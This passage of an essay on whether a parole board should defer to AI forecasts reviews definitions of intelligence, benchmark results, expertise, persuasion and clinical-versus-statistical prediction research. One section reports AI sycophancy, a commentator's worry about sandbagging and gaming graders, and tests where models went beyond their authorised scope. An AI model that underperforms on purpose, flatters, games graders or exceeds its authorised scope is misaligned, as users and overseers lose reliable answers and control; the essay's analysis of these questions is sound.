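2. Does the intuition survive rewording? Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1981 that 72 per cent of people chose a health programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 lives over a gamble with the same average result. When the same programme meant that 400 people would certainly die, 22 per cent chose it.
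3. Do other people share it, including people from elsewhere and people with nothing to gain from it?
4. What would giving it up cost elsewhere, and what would keeping it cost?

None of these four questions settles the matter alone. Whole societies have shared terrible intuitions, and an intuition with an unflattering explanation may still be true. But an intuition that does badly on all four is a weak reason to reject a well-supported principle.

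The member's conviction about unexplained imprisonment holds up fairly well. It could come from a dislike of machines, but she can test this by changing the case. Suppose an experienced prison officer predicts that the man will reoffend but can't explain why, and the officer has been right as often as the system. If she would accept keeping the man in prison on the officer's word, her objection was to the machine. If she still objects, her conviction doesn't depend on a dislike of machines. Others share the conviction, and Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles anyone under arrest to be told the reasons promptly. Without the conviction, it would be hard to explain what is wrong with an arrest for which the police give no reason.

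So she may set her intuition against the official's principle that whoever is more likely to be right should decide, and he can't defeat it just by appealing to the word "rational". The intuition gives her no reason to doubt the forecast. If she keeps it, she also can't treat remorse that sounded rehearsed as a reason to vote to hold the next prisoner.

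## Testing the claim that the machine is more intelligent

Suppose the ministry replaces the prediction system with a general-purpose AI model that nobody has tested on parole cases. The official no longer has a record to cite, so he argues that the board should follow the model because it is more intelligent than the members are. AI companies encourage this kind of thinking. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, the company called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and told customers they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". ("Aligned" means that a model's aims match what people want from it.)

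The official's argument now needs two premises: that the model is more intelligent than the members (the ability premise), and that its greater intelligence makes it more likely to be right about the prisoner (the transfer premise). Whether they are true depends on what "intelligent" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

### Success across all possible tasks

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person or a program. An environment is any game or task that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards. They expressed the definition as a formula:

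Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, described by a rule that picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
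- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

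An invented example with two tasks shows how the weights work. One task takes 3 bits to describe and the other takes 10. A beginner earns half the reward on the simple task and none on the complicated one, while a specialist earns none on the simple task and the full reward on the complicated one.

Beginner: 2^(−3) × 0.5 + 2^(−10) × 0 = 0.0625

Specialist: 2^(−3) × 0 + 2^(−10) × 1 ≈ 0.001

The beginner comes out much more intelligent. Legg and Hutter similarly rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

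But the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. A second computer might have a built-in command for the complicated task, so that it takes 3 bits and the simple task takes 10. The specialist would then score 0.125 and the beginner about 0.0005. Legg and Hutter knew that K depends on the reference computer, but pointed out that switching computers adds at most the length of a translation program, which is small for reasonable computers. Even a small change in complexity can still affect the ranking, though, because shortening a task's program by 7 bits multiplies its weight by 128.

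Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference computer. Hutter had earlier described AIXI, an ideal agent that gets the highest possible score when the formula uses AIXI's own reference computer. Leike and Hutter imagined an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever, and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. If the formula gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to zero. A similar choice of weights can bring any program, even one that does nothing, as close as you like to the top score. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

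They also said that the reference computers behind these results are unnatural and that a good definition of "natural" would rule them out, but nobody has found one. Requiring a short translation to some standard computer still leaves the choice of standard arbitrary. Even if everyone agreed on a computer, the official couldn't look up the model's score, because no program can calculate K exactly.

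### Learning new skills quickly

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet rejected a single absolute scale of intelligence. He argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can make a system as skilled as they like by giving it enough practice data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

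On this view, people are intelligent only over a certain range of tasks. They are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point next.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a philosophical dialogue about Chollet's proposal, grants that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cautions that existing systems may easily meet definitions based on performance, and that Chollet's definition may be so strict that his tests measure a talent for one kind of puzzle.

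ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the series Chollet started, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives Astra a best score of either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

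| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both figures are legitimate. The Standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, and the adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. But it is an error to compare a score from one with a score from the other. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter to the 7.8 per cent that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. OpenAI had already reported how much the same two features helped Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

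ARC Prize also tested about 500 members of the public. On 96 per cent of levels, Astra with the adapter needed fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. This is about the best evidence anyone has that a machine is more intelligent than ordinary people in Chollet's sense. ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world outside them often lacks.

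### Averaging over many tests

Most published rankings use a third meaning, in which the more intelligent model is the one that does better on a collection of tests. A problem with this meaning is that someone has to choose the tests. For three leading models in November 2026, Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives scores on an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives rankings from Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them.

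| Model | Artificial Analysis index | Arena, overall | Arena, website design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 8th | 1st |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | Not in the top ten | 7th |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 1st | 4th |

Some of these gaps are too small to mean much, and ITHome warns that Arena measures what users like rather than what models can do. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the lead on the index disappears when Fable runs one setting below its maximum, leaving the top models tied at 62. An official who wants the board to follow "the most intelligent model" would have to specify which column to rank by.

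METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol three very different horizons and warned that the figures were not robust. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays figures from The Information, a news site, that put the best models' horizon at about one human working week, doubling every 3.6 months.

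A model with a one-week horizon still fails half the tasks of that length. A task's length also doesn't determine its difficulty. Calling a coin toss takes a second, but no amount of intelligence will get more than half the calls right on average. A forecast about a prisoner may be more like calling a coin toss than like a week of programming.

### What speaks for the ability premise

None of this shows that machine intelligence is an illusion. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 language models on 12 tests and found that models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Psychologists find the same pattern in people and take it as evidence of a general ability, though Ilić and Gignac thought that in models it might reflect what they had learned rather than intelligence. If scores are correlated in this way, different rankings may order the top three models differently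 but still place all three far above the models of two years ago.

Progress has also been fast on tests designed to be hard. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. Six months later, Astra reached 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness. Anyone who says these systems only repeat their training data has to explain how one of them learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people.

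The correlation is not enough to support the official's claim, because it holds among machines and he is comparing a model with people. It helps to predict which of two models will do better on a new test, but abilities that go together in people may not go together in a machine. For example, we can infer that a person who multiplies ten-digit numbers in her head is probably clever in other ways, but we don't infer this about a calculator.

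Models compare much less well with people on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

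In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's capability index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because they must be marked automatically, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows much shorter time horizons on real research. Future models may close these gaps quickly, but for now the gaps are a reason to doubt that a high average score predicts good performance in a parole hearing, which is closer to the tasks where the models fell short.

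### From intelligence to the right answer

Even if the model is more intelligent, as the board may grant, it might still be wrong about a particular question. Legg and Hutter give a good example. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth round an intelligent player has learned to say yes every time, but she doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says yes in that round. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive.

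Legg and Hutter say that "yes" is still the intelligent answer, because intelligence means choosing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows. That seems right, and it means that intelligence can't make up for missing information. If the board knows that the prisoner's brother has offered him a home and a job, and the model's file leaves this out, the board may make the better forecast even if it is less intelligent.

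Chollet's definition weakens the transfer premise in another way. A system that learns quickly has an advantage once it has relevant experience, but if it has seen no parole cases, a slow learner who has seen thousands may judge them better. If intelligence is measured by average test scores instead, the premise holds only to the extent that the tests resemble the question at hand.

The meaning of "intelligent" may also change partway through the argument. The official may use puzzle scores to establish the ability premise, then rely on a transfer premise that sounds plausible only because "intelligent" now suggests a shrewd judge of people. The argument would then be invalid, as it was when "right" changed its meaning.

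### Is the better performer an expert?

The official could drop the claim that the model is more intelligent and instead call it an expert. Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority if it is in a much better position than you to know about some subject, and they disagree about whether a machine can be one.

In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald defended the possibility that AI systems can be epistemic authorities. On the usual account, an authority is a person who intentionally tells others what she believes. AI systems probably have no such intentions, but Hauswald argued for revising the account, because a system could still do much of what makes authorities useful.

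Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argued against this kind of view in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024). They held that AI systems, however accurate their predictions, lack the understanding and intellectual abilities an expert needs. They thought a person and a machine working together may be an expert, if the person has learned to use the machine well. A board member with a good forecasting tool could become an expert in this way.

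Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, answered Hauswald directly. ("LLMs" are large language models, and "bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk produced without concern for its truth.) Mizrahi argues, among other things, that something that can't take responsibility or be held accountable can't be an epistemic authority. But a source can be worth believing without being accountable, since people rightly believe thermometers. Accountability does matter when people can't check what they hear. A psychologist who invents findings may lose her licence, which gives people some reason to think she hasn't invented them. A model can't lose a licence, so people don't have that reason to believe it.

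Some philosophers of science say that AI can be called both an instrument and an expert. This fits the parole case fairly well, because the board can calibrate the model against known outcomes, as it would an instrument, and question it, as it would an expert. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI and testimony, argues, however, that revising human concepts to fit machines does little to answer the important questions.

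The impatience is understandable, but the official has to say what he means by "expert" before the word can support his argument. If he means a source that is usually right, a machine can be an expert, but he still has to show that this one is. If he means someone who understands the subject and is accountable for her advice, the members might reasonably deny that a machine is an expert and still believe its forecasts.

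### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

How could the members tell whether the model deserves their trust? In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a layperson who faces two rival experts and can't judge their subject herself. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) points out the tension in using her own evidence to choose whom she will then believe on authority. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence she could use. Suppose the model predicts that the prisoner will reoffend and a prison psychologist predicts that he won't.

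1. The arguments each side gives. A layperson may be unable to assess the premises, but she can notice who answers objections and who dodges them. Goldman thought that quick and smooth replies were some sign of expertise, though a fallible one. They are a worse sign in a language model, which replies quickly and smoothly on almost any subject.
2. Agreement from other experts. Goldman warned that a guru's followers add nothing if they would repeat whatever he said. Other AI models may be no more independent, because developers train them on much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.
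3. Appraisals by people who assess experts, including degrees and licences. For machines, groups like METR, Epoch and ARC Prize do this work, and their reports are more cautious than the companies' announcements. Exam results need special care. An exam for psychologists tests a sample of what a good psychologist can do, on the assumption that people who pass have the rest as well, and this assumption may fail for a model.
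4. Interests and biases. A model has no career to protect, but the company that sells it does, and so may the official who bought it. The board should give more weight to tests that neither of them ran or selected.
5. Past record. Goldman's example was an astronomer who predicts an eclipse, since anyone can look up on the day. The board can likewise count how many of a machine's forecasts came true, which makes this the most promising of the five for machines.

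### Why winning an argument proves little

The board is most likely to meet the first kind of evidence, because the official can let the members question the model and see who wins the argument, and the members would probably lose. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

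Champion debaters argue for whichever side the organisers give them, so their skill can't depend on being right. The same group's earlier paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate.

What matters is how much more often a speaker wins when right than when wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a member starts out thinking the model is as likely to be right as wrong. If it wins 90 per cent of arguments when it is right and 80 per cent when it is wrong, then after it has won, the chance that it is right is:

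0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 0.53

Her confidence should hardly change. If a clumsier speaker also wins 90 per cent of the time when right but only 30 per cent when wrong, the same calculation gives 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30) = 0.75. Winning an argument should count for less when a machine is better at defending false claims. So a member who has just lost an argument to the model may reasonably say that she can't answer it and still isn't convinced, as long as she then checks its claims elsewhere.

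### Whether the answer is the machine's best judgement

The official's argument also depends on a premise that he hasn't stated. Written out, the step is:

1. The model's best judgement about the prisoner is more likely to be right than the board's.
2. The answer it gives the board is its best judgement.
3. So its answer is more likely to be right than the board's.

Intelligence supports at most the first line. A brilliant witness can lie, and a brilliant adviser can tell her employer what he wants to hear. Suppose the model's best judgement would be right 70 times in 100, but in a quarter of cases, unrelated to whether it is right, it gives the opposite answer. Then its answers are right this often:

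0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60

That is no better than the board's own record.

The second line can fail even if the machine isn't plotting anything. Developers often train models on ratings of their answers, and a wrong answer can earn a high rating. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that AI assistants often gave up correct answers when a user merely asked whether they were sure. Mowshowitz says that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. He also warns of sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability. This is one commentator's impression, but he also thinks the model is very intelligent.

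Ability doesn't guarantee good aims either. OpenAI reports progress in keeping models within their instructions. In a test using difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the company then abandoned the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. In internal tests, that model reportedly had not stayed reliably within its authorised scope.

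Even an honest model could mislead the board if its developer had trained it to minimize crime and give no weight to a prisoner's freedom. Its forecast might be excellent, but its advice against release would reflect those priorities as well as the forecast.

The board can test part of the second line. It could submit the same file twice, once with a note saying that the minister hopes the prisoner stays in prison, and see whether the forecast changes. If it does, at least one of the two answers wasn't the model's best judgement. A record of past forecasts would help more, since it covers the answers the model gave, including any that differed from its best judgement. The members would still need some reason to think that the model answers in the same way when nobody is checking its accuracy.

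## Testing the machine's record on the question at hand

An official who can show that a machine has a good record on the question at hand doesn't need to mention intelligence. The oldest evidence of this kind comes from parole, where the "machine" was a very simple tally.

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published the sociologist Ernest Burgess's study of 3,000 released prisoners. He took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the crime, age and number of earlier offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) compares his count with the forecasts of three prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure. They also left many cases undecided, whereas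 the count gave a forecast for every prisoner.

Burgess's count is an example of mechanical prediction, which combines the facts about a case by a fixed rule. In clinical prediction, a person combines them in her head. Both methods can use the same facts, so a formula can include a psychiatrist's impression of a prisoner.

### Seventy years of comparisons

The American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He scored one comparison for the clinicians, but it should have counted as a tie. In all the others, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

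By 1996, Grove and Meehl had collected 136 studies comparing clinicians' judgments with those of a formula, on subjects that included medical diagnosis, bankruptcy and violence. They counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap in accuracy was at least about as large as that between 60 and 50 correct answers in 100. The formula did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and 64 were ties. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common, and neither training nor experience made much difference to how clinicians fared against the formula.

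Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) published the full analysis in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate than clinical prediction on average. It did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and substantially worse in 6 to 16 per cent. Clinicians did relatively badly when they had interview data.

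"Formulas beat experts" overstates the result, since in about half the studies neither was clearly more accurate. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because formulas are usually cheaper. Lower cost is a fair reason for a ministry to buy one, but a tie is no reason to think the formula is more likely to be right.

The gap is clearer in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared the two methods across 17 studies of workers and students. It measured the correlation between predictions and later performance, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect match. For job performance, the correlation was about 0.28 when experts combined the information and 0.44 when a formula did. That is an improvement of more than 50 per cent, though both correlations are far from 1.

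### Parole in Pennsylvania

Experts did worse in a later parole study than in Burgess's. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes research by John Carroll and colleagues on 1,035 Pennsylvania prisoners whom officials interviewed for parole in 1977 and 1978. The interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects under supervision and the risk that he would commit further crimes. The board made a final decision in 743 cases, granted parole in 84.7 per cent of them, and departed from the interviewer's recommendation only once. Within a year about a quarter of those released had failed, for instance by committing a crime, absconding or breaking the terms of their parole.

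The interviewers' ratings were almost useless for predicting who would fail. The highest correlation between any rating and any outcome was 0.06. A formula using only the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of prison rules broken in the past year reached 0.22. Among parolees convicted of new crimes, whether they had used heroin in the past predicted the seriousness of those crimes better (0.45) than the interviewers' ratings of how likely a prisoner was to assault someone (0.27). The interviewers had access to these background facts and could have used them.

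But a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in outcomes (0.22² ≈ 0.05). The formula predicted poorly, and the ratings did worse. An official can cite the Pennsylvania result against a board's confidence in its interviews, but not as evidence that anyone can tell which prisoners will reoffend.

### Why crude formulas win

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. He cited a study by Hillel Einhorn of 193 patients who died of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that doctors at the time could not cure. Expert doctors examined tissue from each patient, coded its features and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had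 coded did predict survival.

Part of the trouble is inconsistency. A board member may give a prisoner's work record a lot of weight on Monday and hardly any on Thursday. Psychologists describe the effect with what they call the lens model. If a judge's departures from her usual weights contain no insight, then:

accuracy of her judgements = G × R₁ × R₂

- G is how closely her usual weights match the best formula's predictions.
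- R₁ is the correlation between the best formula's predictions and the outcome.
- R₂ is how consistently she applies her own weights.

Suppose a member's usual weights are perfect, the best formula's accuracy is 0.40, and her consistency is 0.70. Her accuracy is then 1 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28, so inconsistency alone makes her 30% less accurate than the formula. Her departures from her usual weights might reflect some insight, such as a good reason for discounting one man's work record, but Kuncel and colleagues report that researchers usually find little or none.

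Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinical psychologists and trainees to judge from a personality test whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. He then built a formula to imitate each person's judgments, and 26 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the person they imitated. This is partly because each formula gave the test scores the weights that person usually gave them, but applied them without lapses.

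Steadiness can't be the whole explanation, though. In *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, the philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout describe formulas whose weights Dawes and Bernard Corrigan chose at random, making sure only that each fact counted in the right direction. These formulas also beat the experts.

They could do so because precise weights often matter very little. Take two facts about prisoners, put them on the same scale, and suppose the correlation between them is 0.5. One formula counts the first fact twice and the second once (2x + y), and another counts them equally (x + y). The correlation between the two formulas' scores is:

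(3 + 3 × 0.5) / √((5 + 4 × 0.5) × (2 + 2 × 0.5)) = 4.5 / √21 ≈ 0.98

The two formulas will rank prisoners almost identically, so if one predicts reoffending, the other will predict it nearly as well. Statisticians call this the flat maximum principle. It holds best when the facts overlap, as they tend to in predictions about people, and when someone has already picked facts that matter.

Dawes found the same thing in admissions to the University of Oregon's psychology department. An equally weighted sum of each applicant's test scores, grades and college selectivity correlated 0.48 with the ratings that teachers later gave the students. Weights fitted to part of the data and tested on the rest reached 0.38. The admissions committee's own ratings reached 0.19, though that figure covers only 23 students. Equal weights won't always predict best, since formulas with properly estimated weights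 did best across Grove and Meehl's studies.

### "Totally absenting themselves"

Dawes argued in 2002 that when a well-validated rule is superior to professionals' judgement, they should use it, "totally absenting themselves from the prediction". The online essay *Statistical Prediction Rules Out-Perform Expert Human Judgments* quotes this line.

He had tried something like it at Oregon. His data showed that a cut-off score could have eliminated 55 per cent of the applicants the committee went on to reject, without losing anyone it accepted. Before adopting the cut-off, he told his colleagues that it was already in force, then secretly passed them applicants who fell below it but had some special strength. Nobody noticed, and nobody rated any of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. The test was clever, but it showed only that the cut-off agreed with the committee,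 not that the rejected applicants would have done badly.

Dawes's conclusion is also narrower than the parole official's. It covers only rules that have already proved better on the kind of case in question, and Dawes asks professionals to leave only the prediction to those rules, not the decision.

Bishop and Trout wanted philosophers to accept the findings too. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005), they complain that philosophers test theories of justified belief against their own considered judgements, and so would reject any theory that overturned many of them. They propose judging a way of reasoning by its results. If a parole board released prisoners according to whether their shoe size was a whole number, more people would be assaulted than under a better method, and the extra assaults would be evidence that the board's method was bad.

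By this test, a person who follows a simple formula may be reasoning better than one who carefully weighs all the evidence. Bishop and Trout (2002), in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, call it "epistemic masochism" to insist on a method known to be harder and less reliable. They also warn against trusting the feeling of having understood a case, because people can have it and still predict badly.

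People who resist deferring to a formula often grant that it will be right more often in the long run but deny that this matters for the prisoner in front of them. Bishop and Trout trace the worry to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. It fails as a general objection because it applies equally to every prisoner. A parole board that sets the formula aside on those grounds will do so every time and end up with its own lower rate of success.

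The case for deferring to the machine is strongest where everyone agrees on what counts as a bad result. Nobody disputes that assaults are bad, but wrongly refusing parole is also bad, and someone has to decide how to weigh the two before they can be added up. A person who resists deferring may also have a better objection than "this case is an individual", because she may know a fact about the prisoner that the formula leaves out.

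### When trained judgement deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (not the infinitist Peter Klein) began on opposite sides and worked out when such a person is worth listening to. Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses and admired what they could do. In one of Klein's cases, a fire commander felt that something was wrong and ordered his men out of a house just before the floor collapsed. He learned only afterwards that the fire had been in the basement.

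In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein agreed that trained judgement is likely to be accurate if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably go with outcomes, and people must have practised for a long time with prompt, clear feedback, so that they could learn those cues. Chess meets both conditions, since the same position always has the same possibilities and a player who blunders soon finds out. Long-range political forecasting meets neither. They also agreed that a person's confidence in a judgement is a poor guide to whether it is right.

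A parole board does badly on both regularity and feedback. The Pennsylvania correlations suggest that the regularities are weak. Feedback comes months or years later, if at all, and only about prisoners the board released. A member who votes to hold a harmless man never finds out that she was wrong.

Bad feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story the psychologist Robin Hogarth used about an early twentieth-century doctor famous for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and his forecasts kept coming true because he was infecting people.

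There is some direct evidence that feedback affects how well people predict crime. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that untrained volunteers predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use. The volunteers were told after each answer whether it was correct. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, got nearly the same result when they repeated the experiment, but algorithms predicted better than the volunteers on three other datasets, and by a wider margin when the volunteers, like real parole boards, got no immediate feedback.

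The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, gave a more flattering account of expertise in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They described five stages, from novice to expert. A novice driver changes gear at a speed she was taught, while an expert responds to the situation without consulting rules, because she has met so many like it. The Dreyfuses concluded that a program built from rules could become competent but never expert, and that asking an expert for her rules makes her think like a beginner again. In one demonstration, a chess master played fast chess while adding up numbers read to him at about one a second. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master, so he can't have been reasoning through many moves.

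This seems right about how experts work, and it explains why a board member who can't state her reasons isn't necessarily guessing, but it doesn't show that she is accurate. The Dreyfuses drew on activities such as driving and chess, in which mistakes show up quickly. Someone could have the same fluent, rule-free experience after twenty years of parole hearings and be no better at them than when she started. The Dreyfuses also aimed their argument about machines at programs made of hand-written rules, which today's language models are not.

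### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. Suppose the formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who then learns that he has just broken his leg, and is in a cast that won't fit into a cinema seat, should abandon that estimate.

But experts make broken-leg exceptions too often. Bishop and Trout report that when researchers give experts a formula's answer and let them override it, the experts usually do worse than if they had copied it. In a study of progressive brain dysfunction by Dano Leli and Susan Filskov, the formula was right in 83 per cent of cases and clinicians working from the same data in no more than 63 per cent. Clinicians who also saw the formula's results reached at most 75 per cent, so the formula helped them, but they would have done better still by copying it.

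An invented example shows how often a board can override a forecasting system without making the forecasts less accurate overall. The system and the board each forecast 1,000 cases, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 are unusual in ways the system's data don't capture.

| | 900 ordinary cases | 100 unusual cases | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 94% (846 right) | 54% (54 right) | 90.0% (900 right) |
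| Board | 85% (765 right) | 75% (75 right) | 84.0% (840 right) |
| System, with the board overriding only the unusual cases | 94% (846 right) | 75% (75 right) | 92.1% (921 right) |

The system is more accurate than the board overall, but following it in every case isn't the best policy. If the board decides the 100 unusual cases itself, 21 more forecasts are correct.

Now suppose the members also take over some ordinary cases because they mistake them for unusual ones. Each costs 0.94 − 0.85 = 0.09 of a correct forecast on average, so the gain is gone after:

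21 / 0.09 ≈ 233 ordinary cases

At that point the board is overriding 333 cases to catch 100. The same numbers give a rule that doesn't depend on how many unusual cases the board catches. Let p be the share of its overrides that really are unusual. Each of those gains 0.21 on average and each of the others loses 0.09, so overriding pays if:

0.21p > 0.09(1 − p), which means p > 0.30

With these numbers, the board can be wrong about which cases are unusual more than half the time and its overrides will still improve the results overall. This leaves more room for overrides than Dawes's advice, which was to stay out. But if the board's advantage in unusual cases were 3 points instead of 21, three-quarters of its overrides would have to be in truly unusual cases to break even (0.09 / 0.12 = 0.75). This calculation assumes that the ordinary cases the board overrides by mistake are typical ones,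 on which it does as well as it usually does.

The broken leg was a good reason to overrule the formula because it was a plain fact, outside the formula's data, with an obvious and overwhelming effect. The board would have a similar reason if a prisoner whose crimes were all burglaries had become paralysed since his file was compiled, but not merely because a prisoner's remorse sounded rehearsed. The board could write down in advance which facts will count as broken legs and record what happens when it uses them. If one keeps turning up, the system's makers can add it to the data, as Dawes and colleagues recommend for anything clinicians think a formula has missed.

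### AI against doctors and forecasters

Most of these studies concern formulas with a few variables. The newer systems use a whole case history, and some of their results are far more dramatic.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into diagnostic exercises. The participant reads a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders tests that each have a price, and then gives a final diagnosis. Microsoft's system, running on OpenAI's o3 model, got 80 per cent right. Twenty-one British and American doctors, who worked on a subset of the cases, averaged 20 per cent.

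That comparison unfairly favors the machine. The doctors were generalists, and they weren't allowed to look anything up or ask a colleague, which a doctor with a baffling patient would do at once. The journal also picks its cases because they are baffling, so we can't tell from them how often the system would diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold.

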